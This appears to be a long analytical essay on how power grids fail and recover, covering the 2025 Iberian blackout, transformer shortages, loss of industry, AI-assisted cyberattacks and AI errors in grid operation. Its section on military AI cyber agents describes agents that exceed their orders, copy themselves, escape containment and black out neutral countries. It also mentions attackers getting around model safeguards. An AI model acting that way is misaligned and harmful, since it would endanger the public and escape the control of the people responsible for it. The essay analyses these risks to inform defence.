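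Spain and Portugal had outside help in restoring power after the blackout. In a preliminary account, ENTSO-E (2025) reported that power was flowing through a line from France to Spain at 12:44 and through the link with Morocco at 13:04. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. Portugal's two black-start stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, Spanish time, after earlier failures.

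Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. Telephone failures at power stations and local network companies slowed the work. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on public networks.

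A grid without a working neighbour would have to rely entirely on local black starts. Engineers could keep trying after a failed attempt, as they did in Portugal, so losing outside help would probably lengthen a blackout rather than make it permanent. Damaged equipment is a more serious obstacle to restoring power.

### Why large transformers take so long to replace

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for customers. A region that lost many of its largest transformers could be unable to deliver power even if it had fuel, staff and undamaged power stations. Manufacturers build these transformers to order using a special grade of steel, and utilities have strict requirements for their design and testing.

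NIAC, a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, put the wait for a new transformer at two to four years in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), up from a few months in 2020. The problem is international. A survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (May 2026) still reported waits of up to four years, partly because power developers and data centres were competing for factory production slots.

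Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, disputes that they are scarce. He said in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that a standard substation unit could arrive 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings, and he blames utilities for considering only a few familiar suppliers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but much of the usual wait is time spent in a queue. In an emergency, a government could move the affected region's orders to the front, and companies could share their spares.

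Repair may also be faster than replacement. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a sniper attack that disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation in 2013. Repairs and improvements took about a month, but the crews came from an otherwise undamaged country. If hundreds of transformers failed at once, there might not be enough crews, spares or factory capacity, and factories inside the blacked-out region could not help.

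### From a blackout to the loss of industry

Denkenberger and colleagues separate failures that follow a blackout within 24 hours from those that take days or months. Trains and traffic lights can stop at once, as they did in Spain and Portugal. Telephone networks last until their batteries or generators run out. Water companies need power to pump and treat water, and filling stations need it to dispense fuel. Lorries can keep running on the fuel they have, but oil and gas production also depends on electricity. Fertiliser factories would stop too, but this would not affect food supplies until a later harvest.

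These failures can delay repairs to the grid. Engineers need fuel to reach a damaged substation, telephones to coordinate with other crews, and working transport to bring spare parts. Denkenberger and colleagues imagine a scenario in which a pandemic keeps workers at home. Storms cause small blackouts that nobody repairs quickly, supply and demand fall out of balance, and power stations shut down, with too few staff to restart them. Water, communications and fuel production then fail, which stops deliveries of the parts needed for repairs. Case C could unfold similarly if AI services had replaced many of those workers and then failed.

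A blackout of a few days interrupts industry but leaves it largely intact. People can live on stored food and bottled water, and help can arrive from outside the affected area. Even a short blackout can kill people, though, and *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths from an outage of around ten hours.

A regional loss of industry lasts much longer, because the equipment or the people needed to run it are gone. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disable electricity over part of a continent. A severe solar storm might disable systems at high latitudes, perhaps 10% of the world's electricity and industry. If the affected region was an important food producer, world food output might fall by about 10%.

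Other countries would still have factories, ships and spare parts. Denkenberger and colleagues consider it uncertain whether those countries would help the stricken region, do nothing or conquer it. If one in 30 people died in a region of 300 million, the death toll would reach 10 million, the threshold for a global catastrophe. Even if everyone there died, the toll would be far below the stricter threshold used by Kemp and colleagues, a quarter of the world's population.

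If the whole world lost electricity and industry, no unaffected region could send help, and the factories that make replacement transformers would also lack power. Some places might still have hydroelectric plants, small independent grids or machines that run on stored fuel, and rebuilding could start there. Possible causes include many high-altitude nuclear explosions, an extreme solar storm, coordinated attacks on many grids, and a pandemic so severe that people avoided work. The worst case that Denkenberger and colleagues consider would destroy all unshielded electronics, but a software failure would usually leave much more equipment intact.

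### Food without industry

Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and fuel. Denkenberger and colleagues expect that without industry, yields would fall to a pre-industrial level of about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. They think this could still feed everyone if farmers grew more peas, beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, spread wood ash as fertiliser, and controlled pests without industrial chemicals.

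A simple calculation gives a rough check of this claim. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland and 8.3 billion people. At 1.3 tonnes per hectare, the harvest would be about 1.95 billion tonnes, or 235 kilograms per person a year, which is roughly 640 grams a day. Dry grain contains about four kilocalories per gram, so each person would get nearly 2,600 kilocalories a day, compared with the 2,100 that relief agencies commonly plan on.

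The total is enough, but only by a small margin. Farmers would have to keep part of the harvest as seed, and part would spoil. Some cropland grows cotton, coffee or other crops that provide little food, and the animals that replaced tractors would also need feed. If these uses and losses took a fifth of the harvest, the average would fall slightly below 2,100 kilocalories. To feed everyone, farmers would therefore have to switch land to food crops and stop giving grain to most livestock.

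Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest expanding farmland, including into northern forests. People could not clear large areas with hand saws, but they could remove a ring of bark from each tree, wait for the trees to dry out and then burn them, which would also fertilise the soil. Growing potatoes, yams and other crops that yield many calories per hectare would also help. These measures would take time, and the world has only a few months of stored food. Farmers would have more time to adapt if the blackout came just after a harvest than if it came just before one.

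Distributing food may be harder than producing it because much of it would grow far from the people who needed it. A city of 10 million people would need about 5,250 tonnes of dry food a day to provide 2,100 kilocalories per person. That would fill 210 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. If horse-drawn carts carried one tonne each and took six days for a round trip, the city would need more than 30,000 carts on the road at any time, and few industrial countries have close to that many. It would also need enough horses, drivers and animal feed to keep the carts moving.

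Denkenberger and colleagues propose converting ships to wind power, using animals to pull vehicles and growing more food locally. They also suggest moving people from cities to the countryside. Being closer to the food would reduce the need for transport and let people help with the harvest, but they would also need water and shelter. A shortwave radio network would broadcast the plan and let regions coordinate. The plan depends on millions of people believing the instructions and on farmers being willing to share.

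### Would social order break down?

Denkenberger and colleagues fear that, without preparation, city dwellers would be unable to get food and water. Unrest and mass migration would then weaken cooperation until society broke into smaller and smaller groups. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) tests part of this fear by comparing past blackouts to see whether a cyberattack on a grid could cause civil unrest, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of outage.

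Three power outages are central to the comparison. In 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada for at least 29 hours, with minimal looting and no civil unrest. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left more than a million Louisiana households without power for over a week, in extreme heat and during a pandemic. More than 80 people died from the storm and its effects, but no unrest followed. In 2015, a cyberattack in Ukraine cut power to 230,000 people for one to six hours, without significant unrest.

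The best-known counterexample is New York in 1977, when a 25-hour blackout led to riots that may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. A 1965 blackout in the city under similar conditions caused no unrest. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to grievances people already had in 1977. Elsewhere, Johansmeyer identified only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, although earlier researchers counted 176 and 225.

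This is good evidence that people do not usually turn on one another during blackouts, but much weaker evidence about a loss of industry. Johansmeyer cites research that found only 34 major blackouts of more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015. Even people affected by Hurricane Ida could expect supplies from other states and the eventual return of power. Johansmeyer left places that went without power for much longer out of the comparison because the data on them was considered inadequate. These included parts of Turkey where the outage lasted two months after the 2023 earthquake.

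Johansmeyer's explanation also gives a reason to expect more unrest as an outage continues. People are more likely to turn to violence when they have little to lose, and a government that has exhausted its resources is less able to stop them. Someone whose family has run out of food has much less to lose than someone waiting for a refrigerator to work again. Johansmeyer counts only violence that is directly and openly political, so hungry people leaving a city or stealing from farms might not count as unrest.

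The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Johansmeyer shows that fears of immediate chaos are probably exaggerated, while Denkenberger and colleagues focus mainly on what happens once food and water run out. The cooperation seen in short blackouts could help with their plan if governments used the first days to organise rationing and explain where food would come from. Nobody knows how long that cooperation would last without deliveries from outside.

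### Would civilisation recover?

Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They are more concerned that cities and cooperation beyond the family or clan could disappear and never return. They say recovery might fail because survivors lack easily accessible fuel and minerals, the climate is less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, or important technical knowledge has been lost.

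The first reason is stronger for fuel than for metals. People have already burnt much of the most accessible coal and oil, but survivors could recover metals from landfills, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge, and from abandoned buildings and machines. They could also get energy from wood and existing hydroelectric dams. Rebuilding might be slower and take a different course from the first industrial revolution, but a shortage of shallow coal does not make it impossible.

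An unstable climate could do more lasting damage because large settlements need reliable harvests. But it would affect some regions less than others, and a smaller population would need less land. Knowledge would be easiest to preserve if industry returned within a few years, while experienced engineers were still alive. After that, books would help, but people who had never worked in a transformer factory would have to rediscover many practical skills. The length of the interruption may therefore matter as much as the initial damage.

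A long interruption would also leave survivors less able to withstand a later disaster, such as an asteroid impact. Denkenberger and colleagues write that the trauma might make further catastrophes, such as a worldwide totalitarian government, more likely. Advanced AI might then make that society's harmful values permanent. However, they note that a loss of industry would greatly delay such AI and give the values time to fade.

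These arguments make permanent collapse conceivable but do not show that it is likely. Past societies that lost cities and trade usually had neighbours who kept both, so they offer little direct evidence about a worldwide loss. Denkenberger and colleagues based one version of the cost-effectiveness model in the same paper partly on a poll of conference participants, and another partly on one author's estimates.

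## Deliberate attacks on power grids with the help of AI

In case A, attackers use AI to cut off a region's electricity and may try to keep it off. Hackers have caused several power cuts since 2015, but most were short and none covered a large area. Estimates of what attackers could do with AI therefore extrapolate from small outages to very large ones.

### Cyberattacks on grids since 2015

The best-known case is an attack on Ukraine in December 2015, for which Russia was widely blamed. Risk & Insurance's *2016 Most Dangerous Emerging Risks* reported that it left up to 230,000 people without power for up to six hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Tomes (2024), in *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, says the second attack affected 225,000 people, but this looks like a figure for the 2015 attack. In the second attack, the hackers tried to hamper the repairs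 but partly failed because of errors in their software. Crews restored the power by hand, although their control systems no longer showed the state of the equipment.

Hackers caused another Ukrainian outage in October 2022. It coincided with Russian missile strikes on the country's power system, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The effect of a reported US cyberattack in Venezuela is hard to measure for the same reason. On 3 January 2026, much of Caracas lost power while US forces raided the city to seize President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and later press accounts described a cyberattack. Those accounts suggested that most residents lost power for minutes and a few districts for much longer. US aircraft also bombed targets around the city that night, which may have caused some of the longer outages.

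An attack can do serious damage without causing an outage. In late 2025, hackers attacked the communication and control systems of small generating sites across Poland. The power stayed on, but Cyber Daily's *It could happen here* (2026) reported that the attack damaged key equipment beyond repair.

Ball (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives that investigators had not attributed any loss of customers' power in the United States to a cyberattack. In March 2026, McDonnell reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had still avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

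This record is only weak evidence about how much damage hackers could do. Governments rarely use their full abilities outside a major war, and an army that wants a city dark during a raid doesn't need to keep it dark for a week. But no one has yet demonstrated the ability to black out a whole country and keep it dark.

### AI in the attacks of 2026

On 19 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against a type of equipment common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the equipment had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution.

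Three days after the warning, the *Telegraph* reported that Iranian-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. Sabin writes that important details remained unknown, including what type of plant it was. One security specialist had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

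AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reports that the Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI in both countries. Their use of AI against the British plant remains a suspicion. The clearest evidence of AI use is the code in CISA's warning. None of these accounts describes hackers using AI to cut off customers' electricity.

Specialists interviewed by Sabin thought AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to break into such systems, but had not fundamentally changed how they do it. An attacker who might once have had to obtain a specialised device or study its manuals can now ask an AI system about it. This could matter more for a second or third attack than for the first. *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) raises the concern that attackers could repeat the British attack elsewhere.

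### A $100 billion attack

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the research organisation GovAI, examines one threat model in detail, in which attackers use AI to cause $100 billion of economic damage by disrupting the US grid. Van der Merwe estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

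The estimate is $1,000 per person, or about $140 a day. US economic output is roughly $90,000 per person a year, or $250 a day, so the figure implies that a blackout destroys a little over half of the affected people's output. This seems reasonable, since some businesses would keep working on generators or catch up later, while spoiled food and damaged equipment would add to the cost.

The size of an outage can be measured by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours they spend without power. In the GovAI scenario, 100 million people lose power for 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack on Ukraine caused at most 1.4 million person-hours, if all 230,000 people affected were without power for the full six hours. The outage in the scenario is therefore about 12,000 times as large.

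The exact ratio depends on how one reads the Ukrainian figures. Some accounts count homes or customers instead of people, and if 230,000 homes had an average of 2.5 residents, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. If the average outage lasted three hours instead of six, the ratio would double. Any of these readings supports van der Merwe's "four orders of magnitude".

Blackouts without an attacker have come much closer to the scenario:

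| Event or scenario | People affected | Length | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 230,000 | Up to 6 hours | 1.4 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (no attacker) | 50 million | About 10 hours | 500 million |
| United States and Canada, 2003 (no attacker) | 50 million | 29–36 hours | 1.5–1.8 billion |
| GovAI scenario | 100 million | About a week | 16.8 billion |

The 2003 blackout was about a tenth as large as the scenario. Official estimates put its cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion, roughly what van der Merwe's figures imply. GovAI also considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage and judges them qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person-hour, such an attack would be about the size of the 2003 blackout and more than 1,000 times as large as the one in Ukraine.

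Even the larger scenario's cost of $100 billion is only 1% of $10 trillion, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. If each day without power cost the same, a blackout affecting 400 million people would have to last about six months to reach $10 trillion. The cost per day would probably rise as food and water ran out, so a shorter blackout might be enough. An attack would still have to cut power for weeks or months, or set off another disaster such as a war, to cause a global catastrophe.

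### Why coordination is the main constraint

GovAI considers two ways to cause a blackout this large. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment that takes a long time to replace, or they could trigger a cascading failure and then stop the grid from recovering. Van der Merwe did not find a single narrow technical obstacle in either case that would make the attack possible if overcome. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

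This is partly because grid operators already plan for the loss of any single generator or line, and a company that loses one transformer may have a spare. Attackers who wanted to cause lasting shortages would have to damage a lot of equipment before anyone reacted. They could start a cascading failure with less damage, but the Iberian blackout was largely over by the next morning. To keep the power off for a week, attackers would have to keep preventing or undoing repairs in many places while the authorities searched for them.

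The targets also differ. About 3,000 companies and public bodies supply electricity in the United States, with equipment of various makes and ages. Attacking many of them would require people who understand computer intrusion, industrial equipment and how the whole grid behaves. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that a successful attack would be extremely difficult but possible, and would require months of planning and a team with broad expertise.

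An attack becomes harder to keep secret as the number of targets grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusion has a 2% chance of being noticed in time to alert the whole industry. If the chances were independent, an attacker would go unnoticed 98% of the time with one target but only 13% of the time with 100. Halving the chance of discovery at each target to 1% would raise that 13% to 37%, so a modest improvement in stealth could help a large attack much more than a small one.

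AI could ease this constraint, because teams of AI agents increasingly coordinate many tasks at once. An attacker who lacked staff could use agents to study hundreds of networks in parallel. This is the best reason to doubt that the constraint will last. However, an agent cannot easily rehearse an attack on equipment it has never had access to, and a single discovered mistake can expose the whole operation. AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, although power companies are often slow to change systems they cannot switch off.

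The grid is also changing, and experts disagree about whether this helps attackers. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell that the expanding grid gives adversaries more to attack. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that spreading generation across many solar panels and batteries can make the grid more resilient, because an adversary would have to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout.

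Both can be right, depending on who controls the new equipment. An attacker would have to break into a thousand batteries separately if each had its own controls, but might reach them all at once if one company managed them through the same software. The laboratory notes that start-ups and other firms outside the traditional utilities are already taking over this role, with growing help from AI. The attack in Poland showed that hackers are interested in small generating sites, but the damage they did to some of them didn't cause a blackout.

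### States and lesser actors

According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. Tomes describes a reported US plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if talks over its nuclear programme failed. It is unclear how far the plan had advanced, and Tomes points out that the United States had a reason to leak it, since the threat would strengthen its position in the talks.

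If such states already have the ability, AI that makes an attack easier may not make it much more likely. Van der Merwe argues that the prospect of retaliation or escalation strongly discourages them from attacking outside active conflict, so the effect of AI on this part of the risk is unclear. The exception for active conflict is important because the outages in Ukraine and Caracas happened during wars or military operations, and a government already fighting has less to fear from retaliation.

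Criminal groups and weaker states are harder to deter, but they lack the capacity for such a large operation, so AI would have to supply most of that capacity. GovAI reasons that a system able to do so would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This is one reason GovAI considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it.

That is a sensible argument for AI developers, who have to decide which dangers to test for first. It is less reassuring for a power company, because a worse danger elsewhere does not make the grid safer. A company can also reduce its own risk whatever the developers do. The argument also depends on AI improving in several fields at about the same pace. If AI's skill at hacking advanced much faster than its skill at biology, for example, weaker groups could become able to attack a grid first.

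The attackers' identity therefore matters a great deal in case A. A criminal group using AI might cut off power to part of a region for hours or days. An outage lasting weeks across a large region would currently suggest that a state was responsible, probably as part of a war.

### Earlier estimates

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives an earlier and more detailed estimate of the cost. It describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the eastern United States that leaves 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington, DC. As Tomes describes the middle of its three versions, the attack damages 50 generators, which provide about 10% of the area's capacity, and the whole grid then fails. Half of the supply returns within three days, and 90% within three weeks.

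Lloyd's estimated the direct losses in this version at $130 billion and the total losses, including five years of effects on the wider economy, at $544 billion. In the most severe version, the total reached about $1 trillion. Fortune (2015) reported that insurers alone could lose more than $71 billion.

Most customers in this scenario get their power back well before the three weeks end, so it is closer in severity to van der Merwe's than it first appears. If supply returned at a steady rate between the stated dates, each person would spend an average of about 7.7 days without power, or roughly 17 billion person-hours in total, almost the same as in the GovAI scenario. The direct losses are also similar, at $130 billion and $100 billion. The $544 billion figure is much larger mainly because it includes later effects, so it is not directly comparable with van der Merwe's estimate.

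Lloyd's gave the attack a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, which Fortune describes as an estimate of its likelihood. If the chance were 0.5% a year, there would be about a 95% chance of no such attack in the 11 years since 2015, so the fact that none has happened is only weak evidence about the figure. One in 200 is also the standard European regulators use to set how much capital an insurer must hold, so the figure may reflect how insurers plan more than how often anyone would attack a grid.

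Recovery is the most uncertain part of the scenario. Tomes takes the Lloyd's figures as a plausible starting point but suspects they are too high. Experts disagree about whether hackers could destroy generators outside a controlled test, and many things would have to go wrong for the damage to bring down a whole grid. Even then, Tomes thinks operators could plausibly restore supply within 24 hours with reserves and undamaged equipment. The outage might last longer if operators feared that reconnecting equipment would damage it.

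This disagreement matters because how long a blackout lasts largely determines whether it is serious or catastrophic. If all 93 million people got their power back after 24 hours, the attack would cause 2.2 billion person-hours of disruption. At the rate of direct loss Lloyd's uses, that would cost about $17 billion, roughly an eighth of its estimate. Restoring power faster could therefore prevent most of the damage even if the attack succeeded.

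In 2024, Tomes judged that the leading AI models were far from being able to help with an attack on this scale. Part of the evidence was that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini solved 2.5% and 3.9% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that this part of the analysis is out of date. Tomes's reasons for expecting a quick recovery depend much less on AI and are still relevant.

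### Modelling how much AI adds

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI's contribution to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Because the factors are multiplied, the expected damage would be about five times as high if AI increased each factor by half.

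An attack fails if any essential step fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose an attack has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded. The attack would then have a 17% chance of success. If AI raised the chance at each step to 90%, the total would rise to 43%. An AI system can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed without being decisive at any one step.

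Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from attackers without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two sets of hacking problems. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of 2025 already increased the expected damage.

Two of the models concern attacks by a capable state on US electricity companies. In the first, the company has about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for hours or days. In the second, the company has seven to nine million customers, and about a million lose power. Even the larger attack affects only a few million people, far fewer than the 100 million in the GovAI scenario.

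The estimates for the larger company suggested that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with the most sophisticated work, but that the hypothetical system probably could. In the estimates, that system also increased the number of attackers who targeted large companies relative to small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large companies than for small ones. AI might therefore encourage more attackers to target large companies before it makes them equally successful.

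The weakness of these results is that nine human experts assessed AI's effect in only one of the risk models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, including those for both electricity companies, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. On ransomware, where they compared the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk models may therefore understate AI's effect on attacks against electricity companies.

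Other choices could make the results too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, and they do not include new defences, which may also use AI. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They also acknowledge that asking for average damage poorly captures rare, extreme events, which matter most for a study of catastrophes.

The models still provide a way to update the assessment. Many tests that were difficult in 2025 are now largely solved, so the hypothetical system is probably a better guide to late 2026 than the system labelled "current". Anyone who disagrees with the result can also identify which factor they would change.

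### Tests of attack planning

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reported the results in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach particular goals. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan.

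Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. The models averaged about 250 attempts each, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

The reasons for the gaps are less clear, because Frenos did not name the models. A low score might mean that a model lacked the ability or that its safeguards made it refuse. If it refused, an attacker who got around the safeguards could get better results. The researchers also used a fairly simple setup and thought the models would have performed better with better tools.

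Frenos sells cybersecurity to companies that such attacks threaten, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test because they do not know which models it used. These are reasons to be careful with the 90% figure, but the general finding that some models plan well is consistent with how much AI has improved at other technical work.

The models wrote their plans from supplied information that real attackers would have to gather, and nobody tested the plans on working equipment. Even a plan that is correct on paper can fail because a company has changed its network or an employee notices something odd. In the GovAI scenario, the attackers would need dozens or hundreds of such plans to work together.

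The tests are still relevant to that constraint, because planning is part of the skilled labour that a large attack requires. They also suggest that if AI allows many unskilled people to attempt attacks, their mistakes could cause a growing number of small outages without anyone causing a large one. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them.

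### Autonomous military agents

So far, people have chosen the targets and timing of attacks. A military cyber agent would make some of those decisions itself. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that such weapons create a credible route to catastrophe. They consider the agents technically feasible and think geopolitics and the nature of cyberspace make them dangerous on a very large scale.

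Rivalry between states gives armies a reason to make these agents independent, because an agent that waits for human approval is slower and becomes useless if the enemy cuts its connection. A government that expects its rivals to stop requiring approval will be tempted to do the same. An independent agent's mistakes are hard to contain, because software can copy itself, cross borders and keep running on machines that its owner cannot reach.

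An army might release an AI agent to disable one enemy base, and the agent might then black out a neutral country. This looks like misuse because the army meant to build and use a weapon, but it is also a loss of control because nobody wanted the blackout and the army may be unable to stop it. Under Critch and Russell's questions, the case would count as state weaponisation because the creators intended harm. That label draws attention to the government's aims rather than the failure to control the agent.

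Such an accident could also happen despite the deterrence that van der Merwe describes, because fear of retaliation can restrain a government but not an agent that exceeds its orders. The country that lost power might not believe that the attack was a mistake, and could retaliate. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that experts considered accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack on the United States.

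In 2017, without using AI, Russian military intelligence released the malware NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to shipping companies, hospitals and energy firms around the world. Tomes cites a US government estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, the highest for any cyberattack. The attack shows that a state may release a weapon it cannot contain. However, NotPetya destroyed data and left the grid running, so it is not evidence that such a weapon could cause a long blackout.

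One objection to Dubber and Lazar is that AI agents are too unreliable. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, an article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors. That evidence dates from early 2026 and may be out of date, since Bengio warned in September about agents that had escaped containment. Although an agent that loses track of its task is less likely to complete a complicated attack, it is more likely to hit the wrong target.

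A stronger objection is that an escaped agent would face the same practical difficulties as human attackers. It would have to get through many different networks while defenders hunted for it, and a large blackout would shut down some of the computers it was running on. It could copy itself instead of recruiting people, which would help with coordination, but the copies might all share a flaw and be caught in the same way. These difficulties make a series of damaging regional outages more plausible than a lasting worldwide one.

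Armies also have good reasons to keep control of their weapons. A commander usually wants a particular effect at a particular time, as in Caracas, and an agent that might attack a neutral country or its own side is poorly suited to that. These reasons should discourage governments from releasing agents casually in peacetime, but they are less likely to deter a government that thinks it is losing a war, when speed may seem more important than precision.

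Dubber and Lazar propose political measures, AI systems for defence, and "analogue resilience", meaning the ability to run essential services without computers. An international agreement would be difficult to verify, because states keep their cyberweapons secret and can copy software without leaving a trace. Defensive AI does not require trusting a rival, but an army can use the same tools to learn how to attack. Analogue resilience works against both human hackers and escaped AI agents, and it helped Ukrainian crews restore power by hand in 2016. But it requires companies to keep equipment that works without a computer and people who know how to use it, and companies often automate to save the cost of both.

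## Blackouts without an attacker

A grid can also fail when nobody wants it to, as in case B, where a grid operator's AI makes a mistake. DHS (2024), the US Department of Homeland Security, published guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, they divide the risks from AI into three categories:

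- attacks using AI, in which people use it to plan, improve or enlarge an attack on infrastructure
- attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on
- failures in AI design and implementation, meaning shortcomings in how people plan, build, install or run a tool

Case A belongs in the first category and case B in the third. Dark Reading's *Feds* reports that the US Department of Energy has a similar list with four categories: hostile uses of AI, attacks on AI, tampering with the AI supply chain, and "unintentional failure modes". The last is slightly broader than Homeland Security's category of failures in design or implementation, which suggests that someone did a poor job. It also covers a tool that goes wrong in a rare situation that its makers had no reasonable way to test.

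Both lists treat AI as a tool or a target, so they leave out two routes to a blackout. Data centres use so much electricity that they can disturb a grid when many of them disconnect at once. People might also cut off electricity to stop an AI.

### What AI does on the grid today

AI tools already help energy companies manage the grid, plan for future demand and respond to problems, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). The article describes systems that change grid operations on their own as possible with more advanced AI. *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also proposes using AI to forecast demand a few hours ahead, choose which power stations should run, predict when equipment will fail, and isolate faults without waiting for a person.

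These uses leave very different amounts of time to correct a mistake. An engineer can inspect a transformer and disagree with an AI's wrong prediction that it needs maintenance, but if an AI wrongly opens a circuit breaker, the power moves to other lines at once.

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that AI is becoming essential to managing the US grid. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with. The paper urges companies to add safeguards now, because changing course will cost far more once AI is built into everything.

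The evidence that an AI error could black out a region still comes from scenarios. The large blackouts described earlier, including the Iberian one, began with ordinary equipment and badly chosen settings. They show how a fault spreads, but not how often an AI would start one.

### How an AI error could spread

Operators forecast demand, schedule power stations to meet it, and keep some capacity in reserve in case the forecast is wrong. One area's bad forecast is usually manageable because its neighbours can send power. Suppose ten neighbouring areas each use 10,000 MW and each forecast is typically wrong by 2%, or 200 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical combined error is about 630 MW. If all ten operators rely on one AI model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the combined error is 2,000 MW. Each operator's forecasts would look as accurate as before,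 so checking one area at a time would not reveal the extra risk.

A bad forecast is still more likely to cause a shortage than a collapse. Demand drifts away from the forecast over hours, so operators have time to start reserve stations or cut off groups of customers in turn.

Automated actions that reinforce one another leave less time to respond. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies the risks of emergent behaviour among many interacting AI agents, meaning behaviour that nobody could deduce from how any single agent behaves. One of its two scenarios is a smart grid in which AI agents trade electricity. The patterns examined there include herding that makes prices volatile, collusion that no one arranged, and chaotic market swings.

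Herding could happen with electric cars. A million cars charging at 7 kilowatts each draw 7,000 megawatts. If their AI agents all start charging when the price falls, demand jumps, the price rises and they all stop again. Each agent is doing its job of saving its owner money, and a manufacturer that tested one charger would find nothing wrong with it. The problem is hard to place in the Homeland Security categories because no single tool is defective.

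Darius and colleagues write that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a complete halt. The blackout is plausible if AI agents control enough of the demand. A complete halt is a much bigger claim because it also requires that engineers be unable to restart the grid for a long time, but the agents' mistake would not damage many transformers.

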